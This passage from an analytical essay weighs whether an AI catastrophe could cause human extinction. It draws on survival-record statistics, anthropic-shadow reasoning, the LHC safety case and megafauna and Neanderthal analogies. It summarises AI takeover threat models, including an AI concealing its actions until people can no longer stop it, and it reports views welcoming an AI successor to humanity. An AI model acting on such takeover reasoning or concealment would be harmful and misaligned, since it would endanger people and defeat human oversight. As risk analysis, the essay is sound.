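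Another forum post extends the scheme beyond Earth. It assumes that a civilization could use the universe for 100 billion years, and it gives a future run by humans a value of 100. The other figures in the table are the author's guesses, except the losses, which are calculated from them.

| What the disaster ends | Who might come next | Wait | Value per year, compared with a human future | Value lost |
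|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Another species from Earth | 0.5 billion years | 0.7 | About 30 |
| All life on Earth | Intelligent life from another planet | 50 billion years | 0.2 | 90 |
| All life within reach, on Earth and beyond | Nobody | None | 0 | 100 |

(The post gives the second loss as 95, but its inputs produce 90.) An AI that spread through space and left nothing of value would belong in the last row, so it would do about three times as much harm as a disaster that ended only humanity. The half-billion-year wait hardly affects this result. Nearly all of the 30 comes from the guess that another species from Earth would do 70 percent as well as humans. The calculation also assumes that such a species would evolve in time, though the wait is nearly as long as Earth may remain habitable.

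### What the case assumes

All of these arguments assume an AI that is far more capable than people, has goals that conflict with human survival, and controls enough physical resources to pursue them. The main writers on this side defend some of these assumptions and take others as given.

Bostrom's 2002 paper deals with badly programmed superintelligence in a single paragraph. In his example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom starts from the moment people create such a system and explicitly assumes that its intellectual advantage would give it the power to annihilate humanity. The example illustrates that, given that power, a mistaken goal could be enough to cause extinction.

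Toby Ord, another philosopher, argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humans control their own future, and much of the fate of other species, because of their unusual mental abilities. If they built something with greater abilities and had no good plan for staying in charge, he argues, they should expect to lose that control. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about 1 in 10. That figure includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose their potential, so it isn't an estimate of extinction alone. The comparison with other species is reasonable but incomplete, because humans also had hands, large numbers and a long accumulation of tools. Sienicki and Sienicki list access, autonomy and persistence as separate conditions alongside capability, so on their account a very intelligent system could have little power to act.

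Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put much of their effort into defending the assumption about goals. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues what would happen if someone built a sufficiently capable AI. *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, gives two central points: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

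*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* defends the first point by imagining an AI that loves symmetry. The AI would not need to keep people for their roughly symmetrical bodies or for the symmetrical things they make, such as wheels, because it could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it specifically liked human symmetry, it could clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using few resources. Being useful did not protect hens, which farmers bred to lay eggs faster and kept in terrible conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a proposal they attribute to the AI company xAI, that an AI devoted to truth would preserve humans because people discover truths. They conclude that people would be safe only if the AI cared about them directly.

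*But why would the AI kill us* accepts that an AI that cared directly about humans, even a little, could let them live. Horses survived after they stopped being economically useful because some people like having them around. But according to the post, nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about humans in this way. The symmetry example is convincing about an AI that is indifferent to people, but it cannot show that future systems will be indifferent, because that depends on what training puts into them.

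On physical control, the book tells a story in which an AI causes human extinction. *Resources for Part II* explains that the story is not a prediction, because a few specific choices make any one path improbable. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is easier to predict than the route, since many routes lead to it. Similarly, a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without foreseeing any of the moves. But that confidence requires knowing that the stronger player has enough pieces to win, and critics of the extinction argument dispute that an AI would have the equivalent.

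Each stage of the route still needs its own argument, because evidence for one stage does not establish the others. In the sequence Sienicki and Sienicki set out, an AI-related hazard has serious real-world effects, the effects spread widely, intervention fails, a civilization-scale catastrophe follows, and then survival or recovery fails. The four properties mostly concern the last stage. If an AI with all four caused a catastrophe, Q would be much lower than the survival record suggests, but we can infer little from this alone about how likely such a catastrophe is.

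### If AI outlived humanity

An AI that killed everyone might then build a civilization of its own. This would still be human extinction, but intelligence that began on Earth would continue. People who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether that reduces the loss, because that is a question about value.

Bostrom's definitions leave open whether a superintelligence that outlived us would count as a survivor. He calls a risk existential if it could annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically and permanently curtail its potential. He lists badly programmed superintelligence among the disasters in which such life goes extinct, although a superintelligence built on Earth would itself seem to be Earth-originating intelligent life. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at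 least comparable to ours. Two people can therefore agree that humanity must survive but mean quite different things by "humanity".

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, builds on this difference. Bostrom had argued that extinction would forfeit more than 10^23 future lives, so even a tiny reduction in its probability would be worth more than saving billions of people. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid that leaves no intelligent life behind. But an AI that destroyed humanity would presumably keep functioning and might spread through space in humanity's place, which he calls a "catastrophe of replacement". In his view, this would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive today but would not forfeit the astronomical number of future lives. His argument assumes that the AI could keep itself running. If an AI-designed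 pathogen killed everyone before that was possible, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop too.

Some people would go further and welcome a successor. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), who asked whether it would be "so bad" if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. They also cite a New York Times report that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans over digital life. Koçak and colleagues analyzed the arguments of podcast guests, four of whom suggested that machines could carry life from Earth, or its legacy, to places where biological humans are too fragile to go.

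In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they do care about such entities and hope humanity will one day build minds greater than its own. They expect that a superintelligence built in a hurry would not fulfill that hope. It might not be conscious, in which case nobody would be there to enjoy what it made. Even if it were conscious, it would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. They argue that most possible minds place no value on variety, and that one that reached the available resources first would use up what other civilizations needed, including any alien civilizations within its reach. *Losing the Future* describes a scenario in which machinery encloses every star in a region of space ten thousand light years in radius and "nobody and nothing is happy about this".

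Barnett thinks the worry about consciousness is confused because it assumes, without justification, that biological matter has a special quality that sophisticated computers could not reproduce. If he is right, that answers their first reason but not their second, since a conscious AI could still fill its part of the universe with things that have little value to anyone else.

Philosophers also disagree about why extinction is bad. Some hold that it is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved. For them, a successor civilization makes no difference, because the same people would have died. Others count the loss of everything humanity might have done, so for them a great deal depends on what the AI would do instead.

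The forum calculation's 100-point loss assumes that an AI's future would be worth nothing. If that future were worth more than a tenth as much per year as a human one, extinction by AI would be a smaller loss than the death of all life on Earth. If it were worth more than about seven-tenths as much, extinction by AI would be a smaller loss even than extinction by a pathogen that killed only humans. Barnett would choose a very different value for this fraction than Yudkowsky and Soares would, and no record of surviving past catastrophes can show which value is right.

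## What a survival record can prove about a new danger

A long survival record can rule out some probabilities, though it cannot settle a question of value. If nature had a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity each century, our species would almost certainly have disappeared within ten thousand years. We can put a number on this with a short calculation, which also shows which dangers the argument covers.

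### From 200,000 years to a yearly rate

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall set out to find an upper limit on the total risk of human extinction from natural causes, including causes nobody has thought of. They could not count past extinctions of Homo sapiens, because there are none, and adding up the known hazards would miss the unknown ones. So they started from the fact that anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years.

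They assume that the chance of extinction is the same every year, and call it μ. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − μ. To get through T years, humanity has to do this T times in a row, and for small values of μ the result is almost exactly

**chance of surviving T years = e^(−μT)**

where e is about 2.718. Suppose that μ were 1 in 10,000. Over 200,000 years, μT would be 20, and the chance of surviving would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. Humanity did survive, so either it was fantastically lucky or the yearly risk was lower than that.

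The upper bound on the extinction rate, μ, depends on how improbable a survival we are willing to accept. If we accept a survival chance as low as 1 in 10, then e^(−μT) = 0.1, which gives μ = 2.3 ÷ 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. If we accept one as low as 1 in a million, then μ = 13.8 ÷ 200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that the true rate is likely to be below 1 in 87,000 and almost guaranteed to be below 1 in 14,000. A longer survival record lowers both bounds in proportion.

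| Starting point | Length of record | Yearly ceiling, allowing 1 in 10 luck | Yearly ceiling, allowing one-in-a-million luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 years | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus Homo | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

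An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 adds up to about 0.1 percent over a century, and 1 in 14,000 to about 0.7 percent. These are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower. They are based only on how well different rates fit the evidence, so someone who already had a very strong reason to expect a high rate could still believe in one.

The bottom row is about the survival of a lineage, while the top row is about the survival of a species. The genus has lasted 2 million years, but most of its species have not. Homo erectus lasted more than 1.7 million years and Homo habilis about 700,000, and the highest estimate the paper cites for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence. These figures all imply extinction rates below the ceilings for Homo sapiens alone, so the two rows are compatible. Mass extinctions are far rarer still, even on a generous count of 18 in 541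 million years.

Volcanoes throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometers of material about once every 17,000 years, according to a recent estimate. That is more often than the 1 in 87,000 ceiling would allow if such eruptions always killed everyone. At that rate, people must have lived through several of them, and Toba, which was larger, seems to have left many groups unharmed.

### Why the ceiling covers only nature

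The most important assumption here is that the rate is constant. If a danger has stayed the same or shrunk over the past 200,000 years, our ancestors faced it at least as much as we do, and their survival is evidence about it. Our ancestors' survival is no evidence about dangers people have only recently created, which is why Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude nuclear weapons, human-caused climate change and engineered disease. They also name artificial general intelligence among the developments whose risks people should be slow to dismiss.

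They think the human-made risks are probably larger than the natural ones, though they admit this is much more speculative. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would end in nuclear war at between a third and a half. If one nuclear war in a thousand killed everyone, the risk of extinction that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious upper limit on the natural risk.

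We can apply the same formula to newer dangers, but it rules out very little. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. If we assume that our chance of surviving that long was at least 1 in 10, we can rule out only yearly extinction risks above 2.3 ÷ 81, or about 2.8 percent. We have no survival record for an AI able to take over the world, because none has existed yet.

Natural disease is a mixed case, because modern travel could spread it to places it would never have reached before, but the old record still provides a starting point. Someone who claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of ending humanity would have to argue that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by between 14 and 870, depending on which ceiling they accept. The same calculation can't be done for AI, because there is no natural level of AI risk to multiply.

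Even for natural catastrophes, we can't work out Q, the chance of avoiding extinction once a catastrophe has happened, from the ceiling on extinction risk. Humanity could have survived for 200,000 years because catastrophes are rare or because people usually live through them. To learn about Q, we have to look at who survived particular disasters.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

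One objection is that nobody could ever find human extinction in humanity's past, however likely it had been, because nobody would be left to look. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this bias makes people underestimate the most destructive events, and calls the part of history that survivors cannot see the anthropic shadow.

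The basic model has one possible disaster, such as an enormous eruption, which happens with probability P in a given period and which people survive with probability Q. If P is one half and Q is one tenth, then out of 1,000 planets, 500 have the eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets with no eruption makes 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The survivors would find a frequency 5.5 times lower than the true one. As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in history as a guide to events that would certainly kill everyone.

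They think this bias affects some estimates more than others. It can distort those that rely mainly on traces left on the Earth. But astronomers estimate the chance of a star passing dangerously close by surveying nearby stars, and that survey would look the same whether or not the Earth had been lucky.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much such a bias could distort their result. They supposed that some further step, such as language or science, had to develop after Homo sapiens appeared before anyone could study the record. In the simplest version, this step has the same small chance of happening each year. Even when they made the step so unlikely that it would normally take billions of years, the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 rose only to about 1 in 53,000, and the ceiling of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

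The bias stays small because high-risk species that survive to study their past usually do so early in their history. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science typically takes a million years to develop. Nearly all such species die out before developing science. The few that develop it must do so early, after about 1,000 years, so they find a short record of survival. A species that finds a 200,000-year record probably did not face a risk that high.

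This reply fails if science can't come early. In another version of the test, the step takes a fixed time. If that time is about 200,000 years, every species able to ask the question will find a record of about that length. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. With a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving that long would be the same 1 in 500 million as before (they give 1 in 200 million, which looks like a slip but does not affect the point). Someone who accepts luck on that scale has little reason to say that early science was strictly impossible. Archaeology also suggests that the timing was not fixed. Artwork, ornaments and finer tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some appeared in Africa as early as 164,000 years ago.

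Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. He accepts that survivors on dangerous planets see fewer disasters than they should expect. His complaint is that this leaves out how few of those planets have survivors. Some illustrative figures show what difference it makes. Keep Q at one tenth, let eleven periods pass, and suppose that the survivors find one eruption in their past. They want to know whether the true chance per period is 1 in 11, as the record suggests, or 1 in 2. Start with a million planets of each kind:

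| True chance of an eruption per period | Planets still inhabited after eleven periods | Of those, planets with exactly one past eruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1,400 | 540 |
| 1 in 11 | 391,000 | 38,600 |

On the dangerous planets, survivors most often find one eruption, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But if the survivors at first thought both rates equally plausible, they should now think the lower one about 72 times as likely as the higher, because 38,600 is about 72 times 540. Their long survival lowers the estimated rate, the fact that survivors see few eruptions raises it, and the two effects cancel out. With more periods, the observed frequency becomes as good a guide to the true rate as the frequency of heads is to a coin's bias.

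The 2010 paper's more general formula, for a series of disasters, supports Thomas on this. It has one factor for how often disasters happen and another for how often they are fatal. The first factor is the ordinary formula for coin tosses, with no correction for survivorship.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth in perfect safety and who, unlike us, could have seen humanity die out. Yet if she and a human have all the same facts about the planet's history, he sees no reason for them to draw different conclusions about eruptions. Some philosophers would resist this step, because philosophers disagree about what people should infer from the fact that they exist, and about whether that inference comes before or after they learn who and where they are. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that the anthropic shadow also fails on the self-sampling assumption, a rival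 approach on which people reason as if they were picked at random from all observers.

That post is aimed partly at a popular version of the idea, that surviving the Cold War is evidence of nothing because we would not be here if it had gone badly. This version also has a simpler problem, which is that most nuclear wars would leave many millions of people alive, and they would know that one had happened.

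The shadow seems to be small for natural risks and may not exist at all. In that case, we can also use the record to estimate Q. The chance of surviving k disasters of some kind is Q^k, if Q is the same for each of them. If Q were only 50 percent, humanity would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving ten. Surviving ten is therefore good evidence that Q is well above 50 percent for that kind of disaster, but it doesn't show whether an AI catastrophe would be of that kind.

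### Carrying the record over to a new danger

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to handle a reassuring argument that might be wrong. Suppose that a report puts the risk of some disaster at one in a billion. Strictly speaking, it gives the probability of the disaster on the condition that its argument is sound. The reader wants the probability without that condition. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. Then

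**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

where the vertical bar means "given that". In words, the total risk is the risk if the argument is sound, weighted by the chance that it is, plus the risk if it is unsound, weighted by the chance of that.

In the paper's example, a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed. If it is, the chance of the disaster is one in a thousand. The total chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken.

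A one in a thousand chance that an argument has a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. An argument can fail in its calculations, its model of the particular case or its underlying theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics well enough, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat loss that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which warms the planet from within.

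If the historical case for human survival fails for AI, it will probably fail as Castle Bravo did. The facts about past disasters could all be correct, and AI could still have some property that none of those disasters had. So let X be human extinction, given that AI has caused a civilization-scale catastrophe, and let A be the claim that the survival record applies to such catastrophes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone is 90 percent confident that the record applies. They put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent if it does and 50 percent if it does not. Then

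**0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 0.09% + 5% = 5.09%**

and Q is about 94.9 percent. This person mostly accepts the historical argument, yet ends up with a chance of extinction about 50 times higher than the argument alone would suggest.

Better historical evidence would hardly change the answer. If new discoveries about past disasters lowered the 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent, the total would fall only from 5.09 to 5.00 percent. Greater confidence that the record applies would lower the total much more, to about 0.6 percent if that confidence reached 99 percent. People who want to reassure others about AI should therefore focus less on showing that humans are hardy and more on showing that an AI catastrophe would resemble the ones humans have survived.

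The 50 percent also needs a defense, because the failure of an argument for safety doesn't show that the danger is real. An unprecedented AI might still be unable to reach remote islands, or have no interest in them. Someone who believed this might put the chance of extinction at 1 percent even if the record did not apply, and the total would then be only 0.19 percent. People who doubt the record can use the formula to explain why their doubt matters, but how much it matters depends on their estimate of the risk if the record does not apply, which they have to support with evidence about AI.

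If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, nearly any mistake will have made the estimate too low, because there is almost no room below it. Ord and colleagues give this answer to one of several objections to their method, that an unknown flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower than the report said. The objection would be fair if the estimate were 40 percent. They note that the same reasoning applies in reverse to estimates close to certainty. Hidden mistakes are as much a problem for Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99.99 percent chance of AI catastrophe as for an estimate of 0.01 percent.

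Another objection is that this reasoning would rule out every action, since even dropping a pencil has some unknown chance of destroying the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two possibilities balance. That answer doesn't work for AI, because people have described ways it might kill everyone, whether or not they are right. Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they were wrong and readers should take such reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

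A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt left by the first. If each has a 10 percent chance of failing, there is only a 1 percent chance that both fail. But adding more past disasters does not provide this kind of support. Nothing was hunting the survivors of the asteroid impact, Toba or the regional population crashes, so if that makes one of these cases a poor guide to AI, the others are poor guides too. An argument that an AI would want to keep people alive would be independent, because it does not rely on those cases.

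### The collider and the cosmic rays

In one case, scientists extended a survival record to a machine that had never been run. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened near Geneva, some people feared that its collisions would destroy the Earth by creating a microscopic black hole that swallowed the planet, or a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. In a more extreme scenario, a collision would tip empty space into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread outwards at the speed of light.

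Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, replied that such collisions had already happened many times in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, hit the atmosphere all the time, and some of these collisions release more energy than any in the LHC. From the measured rate, they calculated that more than 3 × 10^22 rays energetic enough to match an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed. About 10^17 collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors over its working life. The Earth has therefore had as many of these collisions as about 100,000 complete LHC programs would produce, and the Sun, with its larger surface, as many as about a billion would. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, repeated the figure of 100,000 in a statement just before the first beam.

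Cosmic-ray collisions do not match the LHC's exactly. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made by two beams meeting head-on could be slow enough to stay. The Earth's survival therefore did not prove that the slower black holes would be harmless. Ellis and colleagues looked for objects on which the difference in speed would not matter. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes, which would then quickly destroy the star. Astronomers can see very old stars of these kinds, so cosmic rays do not make dangerous black holes, and neither will the LHC. A separate argument from quantum theory held that any black hole that small would evaporate almost at once.

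Observation selection applies here too, because nobody could observe a universe in which space had already collapsed around them. Ćirković and colleagues therefore thought the Earth's age should give "no comfort" on that scenario. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already avoided this problem by using the date the Earth formed. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before one had struck. The Earth formed quite late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they inferred, with 99.9 percent confidence, that such an event strikes any given place less than about once in a billion years. An earlier report had suggested that nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. Dividing the limit on natural events by 1,000 gives a risk from accelerators of less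 than one in a trillion per year.

Thomas thinks this indirect method was unnecessary and that the age of the region around us can be used directly. He calculates that the average gap between such events is at least 4.5 billion years, compared with at least 2.5 billion for Tegmark and Bostrom, both at 95 percent confidence. So those who accept the anthropic shadow and those who reject it differ here by less than a factor of two.

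Tegmark and Bostrom set the same limit on their result as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did. It does not cover dangers that arise only once someone has developed a technology, and it covers particle accelerators only if nature produces equivalent events more often. Tegmark and Bostrom include "a hostile space-colonizing robot race" in their list of outside threats, so the result applies to any machines that arrive from elsewhere in the universe, but not to machines that people build.

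Even this case left some doubt about the argument itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a coauthor of the LHC safety review, spoke at a conference of a probability below 10^−40. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a probability that low, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is much larger. Ord and colleagues also point out that an earlier collider in the United States had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the gap in its safety case. Ord and colleagues praised the LHC review for using several lines of defense, each of which would hold if the one before it failed, but did not think the review should settle the question.

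Nothing has tested the danger of AI the way cosmic rays tested the danger of particle colliders. Asteroids and plagues were not versions of a capable system pursuing its own goals, so surviving them does not show what such a system would do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares decisions about AI with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, and notes that the shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warnings. It argues that when a choice cannot be avoided, we have to rely on rough probabilities drawn from expert judgment.

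The cosmic-ray argument worked because nature's collisions were more energetic than the LHC's. Millions of people have used today's AI systems safely, but that record comes from systems weaker than those that may follow. It is useful evidence about stronger systems only with a good theory of how the danger changes as they become stronger. Physicists had such a theory for strangelets, which would form less easily in hotter collisions. Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of making one to that of finding an ice cube in a furnace. Physicists could therefore use years of safe running at a less powerful collider as evidence about a more powerful one. Nobody has a tested theory of that kind for AI, and the main worry is that the danger grows with the system's abilities.

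## Whether AI is new in kind, and which comparisons fit

People who set aside humanity's record of survival sometimes say that no past danger was of the same kind as AI. Their argument doesn't need a claim that strong, and we can test it fairly directly against history. An AI might choose its targets, adapt to defenses, persist and compete for resources. Some earlier threats have done these things, though asteroids do none of them.

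### A precedent for each property

States and militias have often hunted survivors, so an intelligent enemy that does this would not be new. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, killers checked identity cards at roadblocks and searched the marshes where people were hiding. They continued for about a hundred days, until a rebel army defeated the government behind them. But that army was outside the killers' control, and an enemy that had already defeated every army would leave no such force to rescue survivors.

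Earlier threats have adapted too. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, though only through random changes that happen to work. An army can plan ahead, but its opponents are also human and can learn roughly as fast.

Invasive species are the closest cases of persistence and competition. People who settled islands brought pigs, dogs and rats, which stayed, multiplied and preyed on native animals that had no defenses against them. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt explains why most predators fail to wipe out a species. Prey evolve defenses, and when prey become rare the predators starve, which lets the prey recover. A predator usually overcomes both obstacles only if it is new to the area and has other food. Diseases can also run out of victims, unless they can live in another species or remain infectious for a long time. A competitor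 is therefore most dangerous when it can survive without the species it harms.

| Property | Precedents | How an AI might go further |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Armies, genocidal states | It could pursue people everywhere, with no human group that it needed to spare |
| Adapting to defenses | Evolving pathogens, armies | It could plan ahead and share each lesson with all its copies at once |
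| Persisting | Invasive species, long-lasting diseases | It would not starve when people became scarce |
| Competing for resources | Invasive species, human farming and building | It would not need breathable air, fertile soil or a mild climate |

None of the four properties is new, and the last column mostly lists differences of degree, though some are large. Sienicki and Sienicki, who use a somewhat different list, see the combination of properties as new. Future AI systems could work across many fields, communicate rapidly, use outside tools, carry out long sequences of actions and operate in many places. If essential institutions all relied on the same models, they might also all fail at once. Sienicki and Sienicki think no single property establishes an existential threat, but that the combination is a reason to look for one.

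But human hunters have already combined all four properties in the table: they chose their prey, changed tactics, stayed for thousands of years and took over the land. The combination therefore has a precedent, though humans have never faced it from something more capable than themselves. The last row of the table also has a partial precedent, because living things have made the planet hostile to other life before. Cyanobacteria, which are among the simplest organisms, may have helped to cause a worldwide glaciation.

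### What happened to species that met humans

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff gives this comparison more weight than any other. He quotes Bostrom's version, in which humans would depend on a superintelligence as gorillas now depend on humans. People usually make the comparison only in passing, but there is enough evidence about extinctions to examine it properly.

Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as people spread around the world, many of the largest land animals (megafauna) died out. Freitas-Groff cites estimates that half of all megafauna species and two-thirds of megafauna genera disappeared after humans arrived. Among large and medium-sized mammals, the loss was about 34 percent. Steinhardt applies that figure to all mammals, which is too broad. At the normal rate of about one extinction per species every million years, the loss over those 40,000 years would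 have been about 4 percent.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether humans or the climate caused these extinctions. Steinhardt relies on a 2006 review by Koch and Barnosky, who concluded that a mass extinction of large, slow-breeding animals would have been very unlikely without humans, but that climate change affected when and where it happened. They attribute most of the losses in Eurasia to climate, and nearly all of those in Australia and on most islands to humans. In North America, they conclude that humans were the main cause and the climate made the losses worse. Africa lost the fewest species, probably because its animals had evolved alongside humans and had time to develop defenses.

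The extinctions on the continents took several thousand years. A species that breeds slowly will disappear if hunting keeps deaths even slightly above births, so hunters did not need to kill whole herds. Predators usually decline when their prey runs out, but humans could eat other animals and plants while the last mammoths died.

Today people endanger other species mostly by taking their habitat. Steinhardt counted threatened species in a 2010 study by main cause and found roughly 360 threatened by habitat destruction, 250 by invasive species and disease, 130 by overhunting and overfishing, and 40 by climate, pollution and natural disasters. If the comparison with AI holds, people should worry more about AI competing with them for land and energy than about AI hunting them. Freitas-Groff also includes a projection, based on the current status of mammal species, that about 16 percent of them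 will be extinct within a century.

Some of the details favor humans. Steinhardt cites a 2022 study by Dembitzer and colleagues, which found that more intelligent mammals were less likely to die out in the megafauna extinctions. A capable newcomer also does not automatically destroy its neighbors. A study of island birds that Freitas-Groff uses found that each introduced mammal predator raised a given species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters made no difference.

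### The other human species

The most uncomfortable comparison is with our extinct relatives. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of Homo sapiens spreading through Europe. Denisovans, who lived in Asia, and the small-bodied Homo floresiensis of Indonesia also disappeared, though the dates are less certain. Homo erectus is a weaker case because its latest known fossils, from Java, are more than 100,000 years old, and there is no firm evidence that Homo sapiens had reached the island by then.

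Nobody has established why the Neanderthals died out. Homo sapiens may have killed some of them, taken their game or brought new diseases. The climate was also unstable, and Neanderthals lived in small, inbred groups that a few bad years could have wiped out. Some of them interbred with Homo sapiens, and people whose ancestors lived outside Africa typically get around 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals. That is closer to absorption than to extermination, although no Neanderthals remain.

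Some people put the base rate at 100 percent by counting every time a more intelligent human species succeeded an older one. That count is too high because, as Steinhardt notes about extinctions in general, a species can also disappear by gradually evolving into another, in which case its successor did not displace it.

Another comparison is between human societies, where both sides belong to the same species. Most of the deaths during the European colonization of the Americas came from disease, not war. Indigenous peoples survived, but they lost control of most of their land. Freitas-Groff considered including such cases and a projection that 90 percent of minority languages will disappear, but left them out of his extinction estimates because much of the loss was assimilation. These cases are much better evidence about permanent disempowerment than about extinction.

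### An old mechanism with a bad record

Anyone who uses the fate of mammoths or Neanderthals as a warning has given up the claim that AI is categorically new. They are treating AI as a new instance of an old mechanism with a bad record, the arrival of a more capable competitor. They can consistently reject the asteroid comparison and accept the mammoth one, because AI might share a mechanism with human hunters that it does not share with an asteroid. But they also have to accept the reassuring parts of the record. About half of the megafauna species survived, and so did most smaller mammals.

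A gap in intelligence is also not enough for the comparison to hold. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice. Humans had other advantages, such as numbers and tools, and we don't know how much an AI would need them.

Defenders of the historical argument can reply that displacement was slow. Freitas-Groff accounts for this by splitting his estimate between two possibilities, which he weights equally. If AI changed the world at the pace of a biological species, fifty years would be too short for it to cause extinctions like those of the megafauna. If the pace depended on the amount of computation, AI could within fifty years perform as much as humans had performed up to those extinctions. The choice between these possibilities matters more than any fossil evidence,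 because the first makes the fifty-year risk from this comparison roughly zero.

Time also helps people more than it helped mammoths, because people could notice a decline and organize a response within a few years. They would lose that advantage if the AI concealed what it was doing until they could no longer stop it.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, writing in the magazine Noema in 2023, reject the comparison. They argue that intelligence does not decide which species go extinct. Plants spread rapidly during the Late Devonian period and changed the atmosphere, which probably contributed to the extinction of three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. They say one species destroys another by competing with it for resources, by hunting or overconsuming it, or by changing its environment.

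In their view, current AI does none of these. People supply its electricity, chips and raw materials, so it does not compete with them for those resources. It cannot physically hunt anyone. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centers people choose to build. A superintelligence would presumably recognize its dependence on humanity and try to preserve it, so they think mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, is much more likely than competition. Full automation of the economy would take a long time, and each major step would be a "natural checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

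This is a good reason not to apply the mammoth comparison to present systems, but it is less reassuring about later ones. Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI might decide to kill people if everything it needed, including mining, power generation and chipmaking, were automated. Their plant example also weakens their case. Plants harmed fish by changing the air and water, without hunting or outthinking them, and an indifferent AI might kill people in the same way. The essay shows that an AI could be dangerous without being highly intelligent, which doesn't mean that a highly intelligent one would be safe.

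Evolution also probably favors neither side here. Richards and colleagues point out that natural selection can produce cooperation between species, but AI systems did not evolve alongside people over millions of years. People design and train them. Freitas-Groff lists this among the reasons his species estimates might be too high, since mammoths had no influence on what humans were like. But he leans towards thinking the estimates are too low, because an AI's absolute intelligence might matter as well as its lead over people, especially if it could improve itself.

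### What each comparison implies

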